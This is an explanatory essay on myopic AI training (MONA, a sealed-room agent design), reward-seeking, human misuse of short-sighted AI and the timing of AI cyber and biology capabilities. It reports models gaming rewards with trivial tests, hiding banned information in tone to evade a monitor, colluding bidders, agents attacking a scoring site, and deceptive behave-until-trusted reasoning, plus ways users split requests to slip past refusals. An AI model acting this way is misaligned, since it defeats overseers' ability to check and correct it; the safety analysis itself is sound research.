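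Naam thinks such extrapolations are badly misleading. Using company data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's measure are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Forecasters had expected some gap, because an employee who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR times, but this gap is larger than they expected. Naam also finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at this success rate at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

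The underlying numbers support him on the length of the horizon. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that need two to four hours of human work in October, which puts the 50% horizon at perhaps three hours rather than a working week. The growth rate is less clear. Agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Because they succeeded more often on tasks twice as long, the horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months, though that may still be slower than METR's trend.

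It is uncertain how much of this shortfall would carry over to an attack. An employee's AI has to understand the company's unwritten habits and guess what a colleague wants. An intruder is new to the network, much as METR's testers are new to their tasks, and can usually tell whether a password works. METR's and AISI's tasks may therefore resemble a network intrusion more closely than they resemble research at OpenAI. But OpenAI's agents also succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to run its models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs. Code is easier to check than most work, so unclear goals can't fully explain the shortfall, and an AI might have the same trouble in a large, unfamiliar company network.

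The sceptics' case is stronger for biological weapons, because results take days or weeks and are often ambiguous. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's open-ended tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, according to Newsroom America. But a short time horizon on biological weapons work offers little reassurance, because it doesn't measure how much a model could help a person with the one step holding them back.

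## Which misalignment risks does short-sighted training remove?

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI can complete, not how far ahead its goals extend. Developers can try to limit how far ahead a system's goals extend by changing what they reward in training. If training never rewards an action for its later effects, it gives the system no reason to prepare for the future.

### What myopic training leaves out

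Training by reward is also called reinforcement learning. Suppose that a system takes action a in situation s, which leads to a new situation s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, v(s′) is the total reward the system will collect from s′ onwards, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Each step of delay usually reduces the weight of a reward slightly, by a factor γ. Myopic training drops the second term and maximises only r(s, a).

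As an invented example, suppose an AI that processes invoices could spend a step copying the password to the database that stores its scores. It would lose 1 point for the delay, but two steps later it could use the password to give itself 10 extra points. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, copying the password is worth −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1 under ordinary training, so the AI learns to do it. Myopic training counts only the immediate loss of 1 point, so the AI learns not to copy the password, even if nobody would have noticed the cheating.

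Myopic training also removes the incentive for useful preparation, such as reading a supplier's contract before paying an invoice. In a long project, someone therefore has to reward the early steps directly.

### How MONA adds foresight back

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this. Their method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It favours the action that maximises

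rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or a fixed rule. Approval replaces E[v(s′)], but it is based on the overseer's prediction rather than on what actually happened. The invoice AI gets credit for reading the contract because the overseer can see why that would help, but it gets no credit for copying the password unless the overseer expects that to help too.

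The main theorem relies on a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward until the episode ends, but under MONA they run only through the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The system therefore gains nothing by arranging future situations, but it still gains by making the overseer think well of its current action.

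MONA can also do better than imitating an expert. If the overseer's approval correctly measures how well the expert would do if they took over after each action, the system is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. Real overseers are less accurate, so the guarantee may not hold in practice.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against "reward hacking", in which a system scores well in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In the first two experiments, they trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with both methods, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

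**Writing tests.** The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, it eventually wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the model trained with MONA sorted the list. The model with ordinary training had a higher measured score than the MONA model, but did much worse on tests that the researchers had kept back.

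**Reviewing loans.** The model had to summarise an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

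With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

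The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that pressure from a monitor produces it.

In a game on a four-by-four grid, a program was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in, but the program could block the camera with one box and then score with both. When it was trained to look only one step ahead and the approval used in training was accurate, it pushed in one box as intended. The further ahead it was trained to look, the more often it blocked the camera. In a separate run, researchers used the one-step method, called MONA, to retrain a program that always cheated, and it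 stopped cheating.

A fourth experiment, with AI bidders in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their limits in the size of their bids, but settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

In these small tests, the researchers deliberately left a multi-step cheat available, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. The results show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how well it would work on a project of several hundred steps.

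### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the test-writing task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. If somebody left the score database's password in the invoice AI's files, the AI could also use it in one step, and myopic training would reward that step.

How much protection short-sighted training gives depends on the length of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step safely shorter than one in which the system could do unacceptable harm. A weak system's steps might be long, but a very capable system could do a lot of damage in a single message or command, and nobody knows how short its steps would have to be.

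Approval also has to be independent of results. In one variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the researchers used the outcome as approval for the summary. The hidden code came back, because a summary that nudged the fixed copy towards the right answer earned more approval. A similar problem could arise if a company asked a prediction market how well each action would turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden code would correctly predict a high score, and the company would unknowingly reward the cheating.

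Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee what the system learns. A short-sighted system can stumble on the first step of a longer hack because that step looks good by itself. Looking further ahead can also lower the total reward. In one example, a system that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right as long as harmful plans that look good at every step are rare.

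MONA may also make systems less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this possible loss of capability, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 to rely on monitoring for the systems of the time, since people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it became catastrophic. That advice is harder to defend now, because in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, and OpenAI took days to recognise what they had done.

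### An agent in a sealed room

An earlier design allows planning within an episode but is meant to remove the AI's interest in anything outside it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an AI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It communicates only by text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The AI could influence the outside world only through the operator, and all its rewards for the episode are settled by the time the operator leaves. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, presents the design as the first known reinforcement-learning algorithm that eventually becomes indifferent to gaining power in the outside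 world.

Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a gap in this reasoning. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which can be changed. The AI might come to believe that the stored number is what counts, and trick the operator into doing something outside that later leads someone to alter it. To prevent this, the design penalises theories of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. This penalty favours theories in which the outside world stands still until the door opens, and an AI that believes such a theory has no reason to try to change anything outside.

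Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI eventually gathers reward at least as well as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less. They also prove that, with a strong enough penalty, it will almost certainly lose any incentive to influence the outside world. The second proof assumes that an accurate theory of the world takes more memory if it also tracks outside events during the episode. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, is that successful systems in ten simulated control tasks generally used larger networks for larger environments.

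The design has other weaknesses. Nobody can build it, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over, and the proofs don't cover how the AI behaves while it is still learning. The AI also has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. It might threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues think the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, though that assumes the operator recognises which actions would carry it out.

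Their work also suggests caution about MONA's theorem. A diagram can correctly show that a system would gain nothing from some action, but the system acts on its own beliefs and goals, which may differ from what the diagram shows.

### Why short-sighted training may not give short-sighted goals

A system can do well in training while pursuing something other than the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

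Training can also fail to distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Suppose one system cares only about its current reward, while another wants influence next year and behaves well because it expects good behaviour to get it released. If both act identically at every step, they earn identical rewards, so myopic training doesn't select for the first. It would do so only if the second gave up some immediate reward for its plan, or if long-term goals were harder to learn.

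*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a test for short-sightedness. An agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive system does when it behaves well until its developers trust it.

But even an agent that cares only about its current reward may refuse to press if it is unsure where it is. In a variant of the test, the loss of 10 points falls on every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is a probability p that it is already past that step, pressing is worth

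1 − 10p

on average, which is negative once p exceeds 10%. An AI might likewise be unsure whether it is in training or in real use, and deceive its developers because it thinks the benefit may come to it now.

An agent might also refuse to press because it expects other versions of itself to reason the same way. If all of them press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9 points, compared with 0 if none do. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the previous version chose will therefore prefer not to press, even though it cares only about its own episode.

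The essay suggests building agents that ignore such reasoning, and notes that the sealed-room design may avoid some of it by planning with only its most probable theory of the world. In the button test, such an agent would keep pressing until it thought the chance that it was past step 1,000 was above 50%, rather than 10%. One reader objected that this doesn't help if the agent thinks the troublesome possibility is the most likely one. Another commented that current training methods should teach reward-seeking systems not to cooperate with copies of themselves, if their training includes enough similar situations.

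A short-sighted agent can also have the wrong goal. If it wants above all not to press the button now, it will refuse every time without thinking about the future.

### The case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training gives up a lot for little protection. If an AI sends an email, a supervisor in ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving a reward. In myopic training, the supervisor must judge the email without seeing the reply, and predicting an email's effects is often harder than recognising a good result.

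Ngo also argued that this prediction brings back the original danger. Suppose that a supervisor approves any action that seems likely to lead to more berries. The AI will then learn to gather tools, land and influence, because all of these lead to more berries. He showed, too, that the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable in principle. If approval M(s, a) perfectly measures an action's long-term value, then

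M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

is an ordinary reward that leads to the same best behaviour, where a′ is the best next action. On this view, approval is safer only when it leaves out the foresight that would make it useful.

Supporters of myopic training reply that no feedback is perfect, so methods should be judged by how bad their mistakes are. A small mistake in a reward can make seizing power the best strategy, whereas a person who sees an AI trying to seize power will normally disapprove. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each move would not have approved of the circling. Supporters also expect that overseers could use other AI systems to help judge actions they would not understand alone.

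The MONA experiments partly support both sides. When approval depended on results, the loan model started cheating again, as Ngo had worried. The cheating disappeared and the work improved when the overseer judged only whether a step looked sensible. But the overseers in these tests could easily understand each step, and the dispute is mostly about systems that plan better than their overseers can.

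In his report on scheming, where an AI fakes good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if episodes are short. This concern applies to MONA, which rewards short steps based on an overseer's approval of their long-term usefulness. Training without this approval would avoid the problem but produce a much less useful system.

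### Rewards promised from far away

An AI may care only about its reward for the current episode, but not about who gives it or when. In February 2026, Redwood Research examined whether "reward-seekers", models that pursue reward itself, would respond to rewards their developers do not control. A hostile country might promise to reward the AI later if it helps disempower its developers. A misaligned AI that had already taken power could reward those that had helped it. Developers could also use delayed rewards, by promising to judge today's actions later with the help of a much more capable AI.

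Redwood Research considers it "worryingly likely" that distant offers would influence reward-seekers, even though only local rewards shaped them, and finds the possible remedies somewhat unreliable. A large promise can outweigh a local reward even if it is unlikely to be kept. If a model can earn 1 point by doing its job, and assigns a 1% chance to somebody later honouring a promise of 1,000 points, the promise is worth 10 points to it on average. The model's goals don't have to extend beyond the episode, because the promised points are for what it does now.

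This is an argument about how such models might reason, not a report of one accepting an offer. It also depends on whether models are reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes models that want to be selected for use, or want something closely tied to selection such as reward, from schemers, which seek selection as a means to other goals. Training may also produce a mixture of other motives that happens to score well. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, are developing a way to measure reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs. Such measurements could help developers judge how seriously to take distant offers.

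### Which risks fall and which remain

Myopic training removes a reward for harmful long-term plans. This should matter most for plans that reduce immediate reward and bring a benefit only later, because myopic training actively discourages them. It matters less for plans that don't reduce reward along the way, since a system that already has long-term goals loses no reward by keeping them.

| Risk | What myopic training does | What could still cause it |
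|---|---|---|
| Cheating that takes several steps | Removes the reward for setting it up | Approval that depends on results |
| Gathering money, access or copies for later use | Removes the reward for saving them up | An overseer who thinks they will help with the task |
| Behaving well until people trust the system | Removes the reward for waiting | Long-term goals learned by accident, uncertainty about being in training, or distant offers |
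| Harm within one episode or step | Nothing, if the harm scores well at once | A step large enough to contain the harm |
| A harmful action the overseer approves | Nothing, and it may reward it | An overseer who is mistaken or deceived |

Which risks short-sighted training removes depends on what the developer counts as short. With the sealed-room design, an AI can still make an elaborate plan within an episode, including a plan to manipulate the operator. MONA with one-step training discourages such plans, but only if they need more than one step. Neither method would help prevent a single action that triggers a catastrophe and earns immediate reward or approval.

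Mistaken approval may be the hardest of these risks to reduce. Under MONA, the overseer's judgement supplies all the foresight that the task needs, so training passes any error in that judgement on to the system. An overseer who wrongly believes that a water company's AI needs unrestricted control of the pumps would reward the AI for asking for it, even if the AI had no plan for using that control.

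## Why does misuse survive when the AI is short-sighted?

Myopic training changes what an AI system gains from planning ahead, but it has no effect on the person using the system. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe can plan for years with the help of an AI that never looks beyond the current question. The argument has four steps:

1. A harmful project with many dependent steps needs someone or something to keep pursuing the goal between them.
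2. The project can succeed whether the AI or a person does this.
3. Some people and organisations already pursue harmful goals for months or years, but lack the skill for one or two hard steps.
4. An AI can supply that skill in one answer and then forget the conversation.

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Misuse requires only the capability to be in the AI. A person can supply the planning and strategic awareness, as Stuxnet's developers did before they released the worm.

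Attackers' persistence and skill also vary separately. Zhang treats an attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge and time horizon (here, how long they will pursue a harmful aim) as separate attributes. A patient beginner might use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while an expert might use the same model as a collaborator. At least one AI company accounts for an attacker's persistence in its safety policy. Magic's 2024 policy considers a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure.

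Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that misuse "presupposes a kind of alignment", because what the AI produces has to serve the user's harmful aim. A system that aims only to answer the current question well can do that. It may even serve the user more reliably than an AI with long-term aims of its own, which might abandon the user's project if it conflicted with those aims.

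### Objections to the argument

One fair objection is that the argument only moves the agency around, because a person and an AI working together have all three of Carlsmith's properties. The catastrophe still comes from a capable planner that understands power. But it matters in practice whether the person or the AI does the planning. Police can arrest a person. Someone who directs an AI step by step also leaves a trail of messages, payments and deliveries that others may notice, and can direct only so many AI systems at once. None of this helps much against a goal that exists only inside an AI.

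Dangerous people have long used powerful tools. AI differs from most of them because the same model can help with biology, hacking and persuasion, and because people can copy it easily. The comparison is still useful, because governments already have laws and inspections for other dangerous technologies and can adapt some of them to AI.

A third objection concerns scale. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay that builds on Carlsmith's report, describes threats from AI systems with their own goals as the clearest cases of truly existential catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, instead thinks the fundamental danger comes from the power that superintelligent AI would give people and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control. He worries that people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss existential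 risk altogether.

A small group could in principle use AI to take power permanently from everyone else, which would be as bad as an AI doing so. With short-sighted AI, however, the group would have to constantly decide how to hold on to that power in many places at once, and would probably need a large organisation of willing people to do it. The argument that misuse survives short-sighted AI is therefore stronger for a catastrophe that kills hundreds or thousands of people than for a permanent takeover. An engineered pandemic could be an exception, because it might spread without anyone continuing to direct it.

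### How long people keep at it

Terrorism cases give some evidence of human persistence. In *Sequencing Terrorists’ Precursor Behaviors*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2017) used the American Terrorism Study, a database built mainly from US federal court records. They could date both the preparation and the actual or planned attack for 272 incidents between 1980 and October 2016. The median planning time was 108 days, the mean was 310 days, and the longest was 2,438 days, or more than six and a half years.

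The researchers also divided the plots into four roughly equal groups by planning time. They treated the longest plots differently in this breakdown, so its midpoint is slightly below 108 days.

| Planning time | All plots | Least sophisticated | Most sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days or less | 26% | 49% | 6% |
| 21 to 95 days | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| 96 to 285 days | 24% | 20% | 31% |
| 286 days or more | 24% | 9% | 41% |

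The plots are ranked by sophistication according to weapon type. The most sophisticated group includes plots using aircraft and projectile weapons as well as biological weapons, so most were probably much simpler than a biological weapons project. Even so, about 41% of the plots in this group took more than nine months.

In the same research, about 20% of the preparatory acts took place in the last ten days before the attack, and 98% in the last three years. Zhang misreads these figures as the lengths of whole plots, with one in five taking no more than ten days and 98% no more than three years. The difference matters because a plot can take two years even if its members do most of the work in the last two weeks.

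Plots that involve more preparation fail more often. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), which uses the same database, found that 68% of plots with at most two known preparatory acts succeeded at least partly, compared with 23.5% of those with more than ten. Some of this difference may arise because investigators who uncover a plot early can watch it and record more of what its members do. But every extra purchase or meeting also gives someone another chance to notice the plot.

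START also found that plots with four or more participants succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 50% for people acting alone. It suggests that sharing the preparation makes each person less conspicuous, but calls this largely conjecture. If part of the advantage comes from having someone with the right knowledge, an AI could give a lone attacker some of the same help without the risk of recruiting a stranger, though it could not collect a delivery or keep watch.

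Almost a third of the preparatory acts that Smith and colleagues classified involved getting or storing materials, while about 7% involved acquiring expertise. Attackers therefore still have a lot of physical work to do after an AI has answered their questions. The counts don't measure which task was harder, however, since one missing piece of knowledge can stop a plot that has everything else.

### Why these cases are only a proxy

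Most of the plots in the database were not attempts at mass killing. Nearly a quarter of the categorised incidents were attacks by environmental extremists, and half of those with known timings took 20 days or less to plan. One well-known group mainly used simple devices to start fires. A biological weapon or a long campaign against power grids would require more patience than most of these attackers showed.

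The database covers only cases prosecuted in US federal courts, so it leaves out foreign state programmes, undiscovered plots, and people who wanted to cause mass deaths but gave up before investigators took an interest. Its figures therefore show that some people persist for months or years, but not what share of would-be attackers do. Smith and colleagues also measured each plot from its first known preparatory act, so some plots probably began earlier.

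The risk of catastrophe depends more on the few most persistent attackers than on the typical one. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying to use biological agents for about five years, and Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least as long. Good advice can also reduce the persistence a project needs. If it cuts a 40-week project to 20 weeks, people who would give up after six months may have time to finish.

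### What a time limit does remove

A short horizon makes misuse somewhat harder, but how much depends on what is limited. Limiting only how far ahead the AI's goals extend does little, since an episode can last for days. Limiting how long each run lasts does more, because a person must then plan the project, combine the results, notice mistakes and spend time on supervision.

Suppose a criminal project consists of 200 short tasks. With an AI that stops after each task, the operator spends 12 minutes checking the result and writing the next request. (The operators in the GTG-1002 attacks needed less time, but their software did much of the coordination.) The project takes 200 × 12 minutes, or 40 hours, of the operator's time. With an autonomous agent, the operator spends half an hour setting the goal and half an hour checking the outcome.

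In a working year of 2,000 hours, the operator can run 50 projects with the first system and 2,000 with the second. The time limit cuts the number of projects by 97.5%, but its effect on the chance of at least one success depends on how likely each project is to succeed. The table assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently.

| Chance that one project succeeds | At least one success in 50 projects | At least one success in 2,000 projects |
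|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 86% |

A 97.5% cut in attempts is a large benefit if the harm comes from many small frauds, or from a catastrophe that each attempt is very unlikely to cause. But if one success is enough and each attempt has a 10% chance, the same cut makes almost no difference. A state could also hire 40 operators to run as many projects as one person with autonomous agents, but a lone attacker probably couldn't.

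The limit would also exclude some of the least able users. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 5% of the tasks, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project. An expert who catches 99% of the mistakes gets through all 200 tasks without missing one about 90% of the time:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A beginner who catches 80% of the mistakes has only about a 13% chance of succeeding. An autonomous agent that reliably checked its own work would remove much of this disadvantage. A short-sighted adviser leaves the beginner to notice when something has gone wrong, and some of the novices in the Hong trial probably failed because they didn't notice.

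A user can get around these limits. A short-sighted AI can still write a long plan if someone asks for one, because the plan is only an answer to the current question. The user then doesn't have to invent the plan, but still needs enough patience to follow it and enough judgement to see when it has failed. The user can also run a program that restarts the AI with its earlier notes, unless the company that provides the AI prevents this.

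For a biological weapon, supervising the AI may be a small part of the work. If a project needs 2,000 hours in a laboratory, cutting the time spent directing an AI from 40 hours to one reduces the total by about 2%. A time limit on the AI would therefore do little to slow that project, as long as the AI could still give good advice on the steps holding the project back.

### Safeguards that do not depend on foresight

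Several safeguards against misuse work equally well, or equally badly, whether the AI plans one minute ahead or one year ahead.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is compatible with myopic training because declining takes one step, which a trainer can reward immediately. But myopic training doesn't produce refusals by itself, because it also rewards a harmful answer that earns immediate approval. Refusals can also fail when users lie about the purpose of a request or divide harmful work among short requests, which makes the harm harder to detect from any one of them.

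**Access limits** control who can use a model and how much. A company can check its users' identities, watch for suspicious patterns across conversations, close accounts, or offer its most dangerous capabilities only to people it has vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public because of its cyber capabilities. These measures can work even when the model remembers nothing between conversations, because they depend on who the user is and what they do, and the company can keep its own records of both.

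**Screening of physical materials** happens outside the AI. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the sequence before filling an order. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order whether the buyer got the idea from an AI, a textbook or a colleague. Screening also targets the most common kind of preparation in the terrorism data, but it does nothing against a network intrusion that needs only software and a computer.

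The first two safeguards are much weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights. Zhang points out that anyone who downloads the weights can run the model where the developer cannot see it, remove its filters and train it to stop refusing. The developer cannot take the weights back. The same user could ignore a limit on how long the model runs, or try to retrain it for longer tasks. Screening of materials would still work, because it doesn't depend on the developer's control of the model.

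## Does dangerous skill at single steps arrive before long-horizon agency?

A patient person can combine an AI's separate answers into a long project, so AI becomes useful for misuse once it is good at the hardest single steps. To carry out the whole project itself, an AI must also link those steps. If AI becomes good at the steps before it can link them, the main catastrophic danger from AI for a time will be that it helps people who can link them.

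### Three views of the order

Some researchers think that skill at single steps comes well before the ability to chain them. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reliable completion of long tasks lags behind measured capability. The survey attributes this lag to faults in the software around the model, weak tests and accumulating errors.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) supports this view with 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of different lengths. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both succeeded about 75% of the time on short tasks, but on the longest tasks Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time, 20 percentage points more than Qwen. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short tasks, 94.9%, but fell to fourth place on the longest with 66.7%. Success on long tasks therefore probably depends on more than skill at short ones, such as how well a model recovers from a mistake.

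Others think that chaining is mostly a matter of reliability, so that long tasks follow soon after a model becomes very accurate at short ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula behind this view. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

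A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 690.

To test execution without planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then showed them the words one at a time and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B got nearly every first step right, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Accuracy at each step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

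Even if completing a chain of steps takes only reliability at each one, that ability can arrive long after skill at single steps. A model that succeeds at one step half the time would need a per-step success rate of 97.9% to complete 32 steps in a row half the time. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If the number of steps doubled at the same rate, going from one to 32 would take five doublings, or about two years. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what ends the lag, not whether it exists. If reliability is enough, better models will close the gap without anyone working specifically on long tasks.

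A third view is that the order depends on the domain. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) argues that each domain has its own scale of length and its own kinds of failure, so no single definition of a long task fits them all. Its example is a robot that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when it has to do three steps in a row.

### A lag of about a year in hacking

AISI's hardest single cyber challenges, which it calls expert-level, usually require more than ten years of human experience. AISI reports that no model could complete any of them before April 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. In the same evaluation, it became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. The first success on a long chain of steps therefore came about a year after the first success on a hard single task.

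| Date | Single challenges | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI teams solve 19 of 20 easy challenges in a public contest; the first expert-level successes come no earlier than this | The same teams do far worse than humans on the contest's multi-step challenges |
| December 2025 | AISI reports that the best models complete half of apprentice-level tasks | Success remains low on the second and third of nine stages in an AISI simulation |
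| April 2026 | 73% at expert level | First complete run of The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts |
| May 2026 | Near-perfect scores on AISI's longest tasks | Six of ten attempts |
| December 2026 | No new AISI score | Two models solve the harder Zero Energy network in every completed run |

The contest figures come from Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Hack The Box, which ran the contest, sells cybersecurity training and was launching a product for testing AI agents. But its result matches AISI's account of 2025, in which models did well on short problems and poorly on long ones.

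### How much the one-year figure can show

The expert challenges and the 32-step attack measure different kinds of difficulty. A model with a 73% chance of completing each of 32 expert-level steps, with no retries, would finish about one run in 24,000. Mythos Preview finished three in ten, so most of the steps must be easier than an expert challenge, or the model must have been able to retry them. The later steps also take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

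The token limits also differed. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each expert challenge and 100 million for each run of the chain, but only 10 million on the chain for some older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI warns that testing with standard limits may understate what models can do on cyber tasks. With higher limits, models might have first succeeded earlier on either the expert challenges or the chain, so the lag could be longer or shorter than a year.

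The choice of threshold matters even more. The gap nearly disappears if the test is when models first succeed more than half the time, rather than when they first succeed at all. In a later round of AISI's expert-level tests, GPT-5.4, which came out shortly before Mythos Preview, scored 52.4%, according to Digital Watch. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in that round and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs in May 2026. On this measure, models passed the threshold on the chain weeks or a few months after they passed it on single tasks.

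Some of the failures in 2025 may have come from weakness at individual stages of an attack rather than from difficulty chaining them together. The UK AI Security Institute tested the first three stages of its nine-stage simulation separately, and models still did badly on the second and third. Each stage contained several actions, but a model that can't complete one of the stages will fail the whole attack however well it plans.

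Results for a newer model may point the same way. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once and averaged 59% on scenarios that require a whole attack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts any success over repeated attempts and the second is an average. But in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved only 39% of the hard challenges and none of the most difficult, so it may still lack the skill for the hardest problems.

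Long attacks also became possible sooner than AISI expected. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

In hacking, the evidence since April 2026 fits the reliability view best. Success on long chains rose quickly once models had become good at hard single tasks, as the formula predicts. The rise could also have come from a separate skill that improved at the same time. Nobody has published a comparison of the same steps done separately and in sequence, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

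### Biology, where design runs ahead of making

The earliest well-known warning came from chemistry. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that a model built for drug discovery could propose toxic molecules. It listed about 40,000 in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted.

The UK AI Security Institute found that language models first outperformed people with biology PhDs on open-ended written questions in early 2024 and on written questions about laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024. By mid-2025 they could also beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs. But in December 2025 the institute reported that models still struggled to design a common kind of DNA construct from start to finish, even on a computer. They could find the parts but sometimes put them together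 in the wrong order.

Specialised design tools went further. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. Trained scientists did the laboratory work, including the experiments needed to find out which designs worked.

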